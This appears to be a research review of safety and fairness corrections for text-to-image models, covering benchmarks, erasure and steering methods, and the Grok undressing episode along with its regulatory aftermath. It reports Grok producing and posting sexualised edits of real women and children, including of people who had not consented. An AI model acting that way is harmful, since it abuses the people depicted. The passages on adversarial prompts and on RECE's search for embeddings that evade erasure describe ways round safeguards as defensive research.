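Newer image models can write legible words on signs and posters, including slurs and insults. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3, SDXL, FLUX and the older Stability AI model DeepFloyd IF, and found that all four wrote offensive words. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, combines 437 offensive words with 218 prompt templates, such as one for a little panda holding a sign. GPT-4 supplied a harmless counterpart for each word, and the researchers set aside 100 of these word pairs for testing.

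Detectors built for nudity and violence often miss offensive text because the rest of the image may be harmless, such as a panda with a sign. The table shows the percentage of images with offensive text that each of three kinds of check caught. The last check reads the text in the image and passes it to a toxicity classifier.

| Model | Detector for unsafe scenes | Stable Diffusion's filter | Text reader and toxicity classifier |
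|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14 | 33 | 76 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6 | 34 | 61 |
| FLUX | 16 | 46 | 91 |
| SDXL | 7 | 27 | 50 |

The text reader does best on FLUX and worst on SDXL, where it misses half of the images. Image models misspell words, and the classifier may not detect a misspelled slur that a person still recognises.

Checking the prompt worked better in this test, because the same classifier flagged every offensive word in the prompts. A prompt check would miss words that become offensive only beside a particular picture. Kumar and colleagues mention terms that are ordinary in computer security but sexual in another setting. The check also adds delay and refuses some harmless requests.

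Kumar and colleagues tried two methods that change the text encoder to keep offensive words in the prompt from appearing in the image. AURA weakens neurons associated with toxic language, and Safe-CLIP retrains CLIP to move unsafe prompts towards safe ones. They measured the effect by counting how many letters one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the requested word into the closest match in the image. A good correction raises this number for offensive words and leaves it unchanged for harmless ones.

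AURA raised it by 2.56 for offensive words and by 2.20 for harmless ones. The reported increases for Safe-CLIP are 2.87 and 2.65, although they don't match the before-and-after values in the same table. Both methods seem to have made the models worse at spelling in general. Kumar and colleagues didn't test an added vector or projection. But shifting every prompt in the same direction seems unlikely to make offensive words on a sign unreadable while leaving harmless ones readable.

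Their own method fine-tunes the few attention layers in the denoiser that generate the text in images. They generate pairs of images that differ only in the written word, then train the denoiser to produce the harmless version when the prompt contains the offensive word. On Stable Diffusion 3, the letter count rose by 3.63 for offensive words and 2.07 for harmless ones. This difference of 1.56 is much larger than AURA's 0.36, so their method is more selective. Fine-tuning the CLIP encoder instead gave consistently worse results.

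The correction still does considerable damage to harmless text. In a user study, people recognised 78.67% of the offensive words before the correction and 26.56% after it. For harmless words the figure fell from 83.43% to 55.40%, so about a third of the readable text became unreadable, which someone designing posters would notice immediately. Filtering the training data may not help much, because a model that has learned to spell can probably write words that weren't in the data.

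### When the content comes from a photograph

Many image models also edit photographs. The user uploads a picture and types an instruction, so the picture conditions the output along with the text embedding. FLUX.1-Kontext, the editing version of FLUX, processes the tokens of the instruction, the uploaded photograph and the image being generated in the same attention layers.

In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used attention to measure how strongly the forming image draws on the prompt, on itself and, in editing, on the input photograph. When FLUX generates an image from text alone, the prompt matters most in the first three denoising steps, and after that the image draws mostly on itself. When FLUX edits a photograph, the forming image draws mainly on the photograph for most of the process and less on the instruction.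 These averages come from only ten prompts, and attention is an imperfect measure of influence.

However, the safety tests support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues first generated images with FLUX.1-dev from 854 sexual I2P prompts and 1,039 adversarial ones. They then used FLUX.1-Kontext to edit unsafe images from both sets. The table shows how many results NudeNet flagged. DES is the retrained text encoder from Ahn and Jung, EraseAnything fine-tunes FLUX's denoiser, and UVR is Yang and colleagues' own method.

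| Method | Generation, I2P | Generation, adversarial | Editing, I2P | Editing, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 207 | 449 | 175 | 402 |
| DES | 81 | 242 | 115 | 390 |
| EraseAnything | 86 | 265 | 97 | 400 |
| UVR | 40 | 97 | 46 | 151 |

On the adversarial set, DES removed 46% of the unsafe images in generation but only 3% in editing. DES can change the instruction's effect, but the nudity is already in the photograph being edited. EraseAnything, which works inside the denoiser, did no better on these edits, so changing the denoiser isn't enough if the change mainly targets how it responds to text.

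UVR looks for harmful content in the forming image, wherever it came from. It stores the internal features of unsafe patches from two example images and compares each new patch with them. If a patch i is similar enough, the attention layer's output for it becomes

O_i = (1 − α) · Σ_j softmax(λ_ij · a_ij) · V_j + α · ε

Here a_ij is the usual attention score between the patch and token j, V_j is that token's value vector, and ε is random noise. The factor λ_ij is below 1 for tokens from the instruction and the photograph, and above 1 for harmless parts of the image being generated. The noise weight α is above zero only in the early steps. Suppose a patch has a score of 4 for the photograph and 2 for its harmless surroundings. The softmax would give the photograph 88% of the weight. Multiplying the photograph's score by 0.25 reduces this to 27%, without any boost to the surroundings.

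On one test setup, FLUX.1-dev took 19 seconds per image without UVR, and with it 21 seconds for safe images and 25 for unsafe ones. UVR hardly changed the CLIP score on harmless captions. But it needs example images for each kind of harm, and it works better on some kinds than others. It cut the share of edits that showed blood from 65.9% to 1.1%, but 40% of the images generated from prompts about weapons still showed a weapon.

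A service could also run a detector on the uploaded photograph and refuse to edit nudes. This would stop many of the edits in this test, along with some medical and artistic work, but it would not stop edits to photographs of clothed people.

### Grok's edits of real people

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in real photographs or show them in sexual poses. Grok's public account posted the results. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

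They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million posts, or 41%, showed sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, estimated just over three million, using a sample of 20,000 images. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children. The group estimated that more than 23,000 of the sexualised images showed children, based on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could make that number about a fifth too high or too low.

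Most of these photographs were presumably harmless before the edit, unlike those in Yang and colleagues' test. The sexual content came from the instruction and the model, so a safeguard on the text could have stopped many of the requests, whatever kind of image model Grok uses. But a request to change someone's clothes can read the same whether the photograph shows the user, a paid model or a stranger. A nudity detector would also have missed many of the results, because the Center's definition included people in swimwear and underwear.

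On 8 January, X first limited image creation to paying users. The following week it said that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still showed women in other close-fitting clothes. The new rule also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website. Because the rule is so broad, it also blocks images that the people in them wanted.

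The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's new measures but kept the investigation open. In February, Ofcom (2026) set out the Act's limitations in relation to AI chatbots. By mid-October it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same article cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok produced sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented.

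Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system.

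A more direct rule took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, nobody may sell, deploy or use AI systems in the EU that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### Models that users run themselves

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out a correction to the text embedding. Developers can build some protection into the weights before release, which is why Kumar and colleagues chose fine-tuning. Developers can also filter the training data, although Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced sexual images after this filtering. Both approaches affect every user of the model, including those with a legitimate use for the images it can no longer generate.

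The law can apply to people who misuse a model or offer it to others to misuse. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the EU's ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models. They also propose duties for app stores, payment providers and web hosts. These companies would be easier to find than individual users, but they would have to check far more customers.

### Harm that depends on context

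The same image can be acceptable in one situation and harmful in another. A generated photograph of a flooded street can illustrate a novel, but it misleads people if a caption presents it as news from a real town. An intimate picture may be fine if the person in it agreed to it, but is abusive otherwise.

A safeguard that checks only the prompt and the image can't distinguish requests made with the depicted person's consent from those made without it. Suppose a service receives 1,000 similar requests to put someone in swimwear, 900 with consent and 100 without. Allowing them all produces 100 harmful images, and refusing them all blocks 900 harmless ones. Refusing half at random leaves about 50 harmful images and blocks about 450 harmless ones. A better detector can't improve on this, because the image doesn't show whether the person consented.

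The same problem affects methods that change the model. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, explain that concept erasure assumes that a model represents different concepts at least partly separately. This assumption is plausible for nudity or a painter's style, but the model could not have learned from its training images whether a particular stranger consents. Yang and colleagues recommend combining UVR with human oversight or moderation that considers context when the judgement depends on intent or use, as it can in medicine, art and journalism.

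Human review is expensive at this scale, and reviewers may not be able to tell who consented. During the nine days that Conger and colleagues studied, Grok posted about 490,000 images a day. At ten seconds per image, checking them all would take about 170 people working eight-hour shifts. A service could require proof of consent before it edits an image of a recognisable person, but it would have to collect sensitive personal data and turn away people who only want to retouch a family photograph.

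A label identifying an image as AI-generated could help with a false news caption, but it does less for someone shown naked without consent, who may be harmed even if everyone knows the picture is fake. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen makes this point to defend the ban, which targets the tools themselves. Providers still need to know how the ban applies to a general image editor with both consensual and non-consensual uses. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

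Rules that apply after publication come too late for many victims. According to Shultz and colleagues, new rules in the United States and Britain require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU has no fixed deadline. At the average rate of the Grok episode, about 400,000 more sexualised images of women would appear in 48 hours.

Shultz and colleagues also searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. The women were about one in six of all women members, but the count includes members who weren't shown in a deepfake. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 were listed on pages with a link to an image-generation tool beside their biography or portrait, which makes abuse easier but doesn't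 show that anyone had made an image.

Vergnolle doubts that new bans are the best answer and would rather regulators enforce existing rules. Shultz and colleagues object that the EU's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of these images are on small sites, often outside the EU. Both can be right, because X was already subject to those duties when Grok posted its images, but enforcing them more strictly would not reach a small offshore site.

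## Whether safety and fairness corrections work together

People who run image services probably want to reduce both harmful images and social bias, and several research groups offer a single method for both. "A single method" can mean three things. The same technique may produce either a safety correction or a fairness correction, depending on its training. Both corrections may act on the same image without weakening each other. Alternatively, one correction may both make the images safer and balance the mix of people in them.

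There is good evidence only that the same training procedure can produce both safety and fairness corrections. Li and colleagues used one procedure to train safety vectors and fairness vectors, and both worked. Sreelatha and colleagues did much the same with RespoDiff, as did Azam and Akhtar (2025) in *Plug-and-Play Interpretable Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, whose system acts on both the text embedding and the denoiser. Na and colleagues tried STG on gender as well as on nudity and violence, and Mansi and colleagues used CO-ALIGN both for fairness and to help erase nudity. All of these groups measured safety and fairness in separate tests. The evidence for applying both corrections to one image is a few example pictures, and none of the groups tested whether a single correction achieves both aims.

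### Adding a safety vector and a fairness vector

Direction vectors are easy to combine, because the software can simply add them all to the prompt's embedding P:

P ← P + Σ β_i d_i

Each d_i is a learned vector, such as "male", "black" or "safe", and β_i is its strength. Li and colleagues show the results only in example pictures. Several attributes can appear together, but each vector may lose some of its effect. Li and colleagues note that the "safe" vector in particular has less effect as they add more vectors.

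They give no flagged rates for these combinations, so the size of the loss is unknown, but it could be substantial. The safe vector alone lowered the flagged rate on I2P from 0.40 to 0.12. If adding gender and race vectors halved that reduction, the rate would be 0.26.

Why the safe vector weakens is unclear, since the sum still contains all of it. Another vector may partly point the opposite way and cancel some of it. The denoiser also doesn't respond linearly to the embedding, and training never paired the safe vector with an embedding that another vector had already shifted. An operator could try raising β for the safe vector, but this might change the picture more.

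Sreelatha and colleagues made the closest measurement when they combined gender and race corrections in RespoDiff. With both at full strength, the deviation ratio for gender rose from 0.14 to 0.20, while the ratio for race fell from 0.16 to 0.14. Setting the gender correction to 1.1 and the race correction to 0.9 brought the ratios back to 0.15 and 0.16. It is encouraging that this interference was mild and easy to fix, but interference may be more serious for safety, because a harmful image can't be offset by other images in the way that failures of the "male" and "female" vectors can cancel out in the overall mix.

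Another option would be to train one vector for each combination, such as "female and safe". Li and colleagues' training target could include both aims:

ψ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t) + w · ( ε_θ(z_t, c_f, t) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t) ) − v · ( ε_θ(z_t, c_u, t) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t) )

Here c_f is the embedding of "a female person", c_u is the embedding of the unsafe concept, and w and v set the two strengths. The software would then draw at random from vectors that already include the safety correction. This would come close to a single correction for both aims, but Li and colleagues did not try it.

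The formula also shows how the two aims could conflict. Suppose that, for one value in its output, the denoiser predicts 0.2 without a prompt, 0.3 for "a female person" and 0.25 for "nude". With w = v = 2, the target is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3, whereas the fairness term alone would give 0.4. The safety term cancels more of the push towards "female" when the model's predictions for "nude" are more similar to those for "a female person".

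### How the mix of people changes the flagged rate

Safety requires keeping every image out of the harmful region, and fairness requires controlling the mix of groups across many images. Both requirements can be met at once, since a set of harmless images can show as many women as men. They interact only when some harmful images remain and the model produces them more often for one group than another.

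Let p_g be the share of images that show group g, and r_g the flagged rate within that group. The overall flagged rate is then

R = Σ p_g · r_g

In a hypothetical example, a detector flags 12% of a model's images of women and 4% of its images of men. If 84% of the images show men, the overall rate is 0.16 × 12% + 0.84 × 4% = 5.28%. A fairness correction that produces an even mix raises the overall rate by about half, to 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 4% = 8%, even though the rates for women and men stay the same.

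A safety correction would have to cut both groups' rates by 34% to bring the total back to 5.28%, which the better methods can easily do. If a correction cut both rates by 70%, the reduction the safe vector achieved on I2P, the balanced set's flagged rate would be 2.4%. The mixture effect is therefore a poor reason to avoid fairness corrections, but someone who compares only overall rates could wrongly conclude that the "female" vector adds nudity. Reporting the rate for each group would prevent this mistake.

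Balancing the genders can also lower the overall rate. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight image models and found that even a neutral prompt such as "a clear photo of a person" often gives a large majority of women. If 84% of the images show women, the same invented rates give an overall rate of 10.72%, and balancing the genders lowers it to 8%.

However, a fairness vector could change how often images of a group contain nudity, as well as how often the group appears. In Schramowski and colleagues' tests, "japanese body" produced nudes more than twice as often as the average country prompt. If a vector towards "Asian" carries some of that association, it could make nudity more common in the images it acts on. Li and colleagues' fairness tests can't detect this because they only count how often each group appears.

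Safety filters can also unbalance an even gender mix. Suppose a service generates 50 pictures of women and 50 of men, then discards flagged pictures at the rates above. It keeps 44 pictures of women and 48 of men, so women make up 47.8% of what users see. The shift is small in this example, but it grows with the gap between the groups' rates. A service could avoid it by replacing each discarded picture with a new one that uses the same gender vector, instead of selecting a gender at random again.

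### Safety measures that affect women and men differently

OpenAI reported in 2022 that filtering sexual images out of its training data had worsened the gender balance of its image model. This is likely whenever the removed images show mostly women, because fewer women then remain in the data.

Later work found uneven effects in concept erasure too. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced RECE, which builds on UCE. UCE can edit the denoiser so that "nudity" has the same effect as an empty prompt. RECE then searches for another embedding that still makes the edited model produce nudity:

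min over c′ of Σ ‖W_new c′ − W_old c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

Here c is the original embedding of "nudity", and W_old and W_new are the weight matrices before and after the edit. The second term keeps c′ small, which limits the damage to other concepts. RECE erases c′ as well and repeats the search. The whole procedure takes about three seconds.

Gong and colleagues generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and used NudeNet to count exposed breasts and genitalia separately for women and men. Selective Amnesia and Concept Ablation are other methods that retrain the denoiser to forget a concept. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

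| Method | Female parts | Reduction | Male parts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 204 | – | 56 | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 77 | 62% | 37 | 34% |
| Selective Amnesia | 48 | 76% | 4 | 93% |
| UCE | 37 | 82% | 27 | 52% |
| ESD | 15 | 93% | 13 | 77% |
| RECE | 8 | 96% | 10 | 82% |
| Concept Ablation | 7 | 97% | 19 | 66% |

Every method except Selective Amnesia removed a larger share of female nudity than of male nudity. Gong and colleagues trace this to the word "nudity". When they generated 60 images from v1.4 using only that word as the prompt, NudeNet found 89 female body parts and one male body part. Erasing what the model associates with "nudity" therefore mostly erases naked women. A developer could try to correct this by adding "naked man" as a separate concept to erase.

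Bare chests, which arguably don't count as failed erasure in men, account for 46 of the 56 male detections. But the counts for genitalia show the same pattern. RECE reduced them from 21 to 0 for women and from 10 to 4 for men. Concept Ablation reduced them from 21 to 1 for women and left the count for men at 10. These numbers are small, and because they don't include how many women appear in the images, they can't show whether a method reduced female nudity by dressing women or by drawing fewer of them.

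*EMMA*, a later benchmark by Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), comes closer to testing this. They evaluated five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, art styles and logos as well as the seven I2P categories. To measure bias, they compared images from neutral prompts such as "a person" with images from prompts that name a gender or ethnicity. If the neutral images are more like the male ones than the female ones, the model is biased towards men. They found that erasure can increase bias towards men and towards white people, by an amount that depends on the method. The finding covers erasure in general, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from erasing sexual content.

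Before EMMA, researchers rarely looked for this side effect. Wei and colleagues list 19 earlier papers that propose or benchmark erasure methods, and only the one on UCE assessed bias by gender or ethnicity. Tu and colleagues warn that the choice of concepts to erase may affect some groups more than others.

The shift could be a case of erasure spreading to related concepts. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erased one object, such as "cat", and then prompted for similar ones, such as "tiger". CLIP recognised the similar object in 85% of the original model's images. After erasure, the figure was between 64% and 66% for four of the five methods and 83% for the fifth, UCE. If v1.4 links nudity almost entirely with women, erasing nudity might make the model less likely to draw a woman when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

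The same could happen with Li and colleagues' safe vector. They add it to every prompt, including "a photo of a nurse", so even a slight lean towards "male" would affect many ordinary images. The lean would also weaken the "female" vector when both vectors are used together. A developer can check for a lean without generating images by computing the cosine between the safe vector and the difference between the "female" and "male" vectors. Projection could remove the lean, though the safe vector might then protect less well. The more reliable check is to generate images for the 36 WinoBias professions with only the safe vector on and count how many show each gender.

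### Detectors that treat the same clothing differently

Some of the difference between women and men comes from the detector's settings. Li and colleagues count a picture as nude if NudeNet finds exposed buttocks, an exposed anus, female or male genitalia, or female breasts. Male breasts are not on their list, so a picture of a topless woman counts as harmful while one of a topless man does not.

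In Gong and colleagues' counts, NudeNet found 3.6 female body parts for every male one in v1.4's images when male breasts were included, and more than 20 for every male one when they were excluded.

The shorter list counts a woman's bare breasts as nudity but not a man's bare chest. That is defensible, because many people and many websites' rules make the same distinction, and a safety test should presumably measure what users would object to. But those norms differ between countries and situations, and the flagged rate looks neutral even though it depends on one of them. The list also affects the mixture argument. If a fairness correction replaces some shirtless men with shirtless women, the flagged rate rises even though everyone wears the same amount of clothing.

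For the added vector, the list of body parts counted as nudity affects only the measurement, because training doesn't use NudeNet. A method that uses a detector to guide generation would reproduce the different treatment of male and female chests in the pictures, covering women and leaving men as they are. Publishing the flagged rate both with and without male chests would at least show how much a result depends on the definition of nudity.

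### Two systems that act inside the denoiser

RespoDiff (September 2025) trains its two modules separately for each concept. In the version that worked best, they are fixed sets of numbers added at the U-Net's bottleneck. To learn "woman", the first module makes the denoiser's prediction for "a person" match the original prediction for "a woman":

L_resp = ‖ ε_resp("a person") − ε("a woman") ‖²

The loss for the second module measures how far both modules together move the prediction for "a person":

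L_sem = ‖ ε_both("a person") − ε("a person") ‖²

These losses conflict. With only the first module, the deviation ratio for gender was 0.12 and the CLIP score for the profession prompts was 26.12. Adding the second module at its normal weight of 0.5 raised these to 0.14 and 27.30. At a weight of 4, the CLIP score improved slightly to 27.53, but the deviation ratio rose to 0.29.

For fairness, RespoDiff uses the same kind of random draw as Li and colleagues. For safety, it adds one correction to steer images away from violence and another to steer them away from nudity. Sreelatha and colleagues trained the safety corrections on the neutral prompt "a scene" and the fairness corrections on "a person". Like Li and colleagues' vectors, the two kinds of correction were never combined during training.

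Azam and Akhtar's dual-space system (March 2025) has one module for the text embedding and another for the denoiser. The text module is a small network that learns to reproduce the text encoder's output for prompts about chosen concepts, such as "female", "elderly" or "violence". At generation time, the software adds the module's output to the embedding z of the user's prompt:

z_final = z + Σ γ_k z_k

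Here z_k represents concept k and γ_k sets its strength. The other module does the same with the denoiser's internal values and gives the best control during the first 30% of the steps.

Azam and Akhtar use whitening to keep one concept from bringing in another. Whitening subtracts the average from the learned representations and multiplies them by a matrix that removes the correlations between their dimensions. Azam and Akhtar then blend the whitened and original versions. Reducing interference in this way might help when safety and fairness corrections are combined. However, whitening can only separate concepts within the learned representations, so the denoiser may still associate nudity with women.

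All the scores in the table are for Stable Diffusion v1.4, before and after correction.

| Method | Gender deviation ratio | Race deviation ratio | Flagged rate on I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added vector | 0.68 → 0.19 | 0.55 → 0.13 | 0.40 → 0.12 |
| RespoDiff | 0.68 → 0.14 | 0.56 → 0.16 | 0.41 → 0.16 |
| Dual-space control | 0.67 → 0.05 | – | 0.41 → 0.20 |

The table gives v1.4's average flagged rate as 0.41, the mean of Sreelatha and colleagues' scores for the seven I2P categories. They report an average of 0.27, which can't be right because the seven scores range from 0.34 to 0.51. Using 0.41 makes RespoDiff's improvement larger than the published one. Azam and Akhtar don't name the attribute their 0.05 measures, but it is probably gender, because the starting value of 0.67 fits v1.4's gender bias. For race, they list only five professions, with ratios of 0.07 or 0.08 after correction.

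None of the three methods clearly leads on both safety and fairness. The dual-space system has the best gender balance but the highest remaining flagged rate, about the same as Safe Latent Diffusion's in the same test. The added vector has the lowest flagged rate and the worst gender balance. These rankings could change under a common protocol, since the teams generated different numbers of images and may have used different detector settings.

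RespoDiff's safety correction lowers image quality more than its fairness corrections do. FID, where lower is better, rose from 14.09 to 17.89 with the safety correction and to 14.91 with the gender correction, but fell to 12.82 with the race correction. On SDXL, the safety correction cut the flagged rate from 0.34 to 0.17 while raising FID only from 13.68 to 13.90.

Azam and Akhtar describe their system as controlling fairness and safety simultaneously, and its design would allow that. But they report fairness and safety scores from separate tests, and their pictures of combined concepts mix gender, race and age, along with smiles and glasses. In pictures of a doctor that show the effects of the text module and the denoiser module separately, the text module changes the person's appearance and clothing more strongly. They don't report separate scores for the two modules, so it is unclear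 how much of the improvement comes from the text embedding.

RespoDiff suggests more clearly that changing the text embedding alone can reduce gender bias. A smaller version of FLUX has no U-Net bottleneck, so Sreelatha and colleagues applied the modules to the text representations instead. The deviation ratio for gender fell from 0.71 to 0.27, though images matched the prompts slightly less well. They did not report a safety test for this version.

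### What a joint test would have to measure

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *T2ISafety*, built a benchmark that covers both aims, along with privacy. It has about 70,000 prompts in 44 categories, and they trained a model called ImageGuard on images that people had labelled. For harmful content and privacy, the benchmark reports the share of safe images. For fairness, it uses the normalised Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares:

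D = 1 − H(P) / log n

H(P) is the entropy of the mix of groups and n is the number of groups. D is 0 for equal shares and 1 when only one group appears. An 84-to-16 split gives a D of 0.37 but a deviation ratio of 0.68, so the two scales aren't interchangeable.

Li, Shi and colleagues tested 12 diffusion models and found persistent racial imbalance and a tendency to produce toxic images. But ImageGuard judges fairness and harm under separate instructions, and the benchmark reports them as separate scores, so neither score would show whether most of a model's harmful images depict women. HoloFair measures only fairness. None of these systems or benchmarks reports safety and fairness scores for the same images.

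The tools for such a test already exist, since ImageGuard could label each picture for harm and for gender, age and race. A researcher could run the same prompts and seeds with no correction, with each correction alone and with both. Comparing the flagged rate within each group would separate the mixture effect from a real change in risk. Comparing the mix of groups would show whether the safety correction makes women rarer. About 1,300 images per setting would distinguish a 5.28% rate from an 8% rate with reasonable confidence.

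The same pair of labels could also train a single correction for both aims. Chen and colleagues fine-tune an image model by generating a batch of N pictures for a prompt and rewarding the rarer groups. Before some rescaling, a picture from group k earns

r = log( (N − N_k) / N_k )

where N_k is the number of pictures of that group. In a batch of 12 men and four women, each man earns −1.1 and each woman 1.1. A safety detector could add a penalty for every harmful picture. The model would then gain little by avoiding harm through drawing fewer women, because the group reward would push them back up. This approach changes the model's weights, but a developer could in principle train vectors for the text embedding with the same reward.

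Choosing the prompts may be the hardest part of a joint test. WinoBias prompts such as "a photo of a lawyer" leave gender open but should seldom produce nudity or violence. I2P prompts can produce such content but were not written to leave gender and race open. A few hundred prompts such as "a person sunbathing" or "a boxer after a fight" would work better than either existing set, because they leave gender and race open and can also produce nudity or violence.
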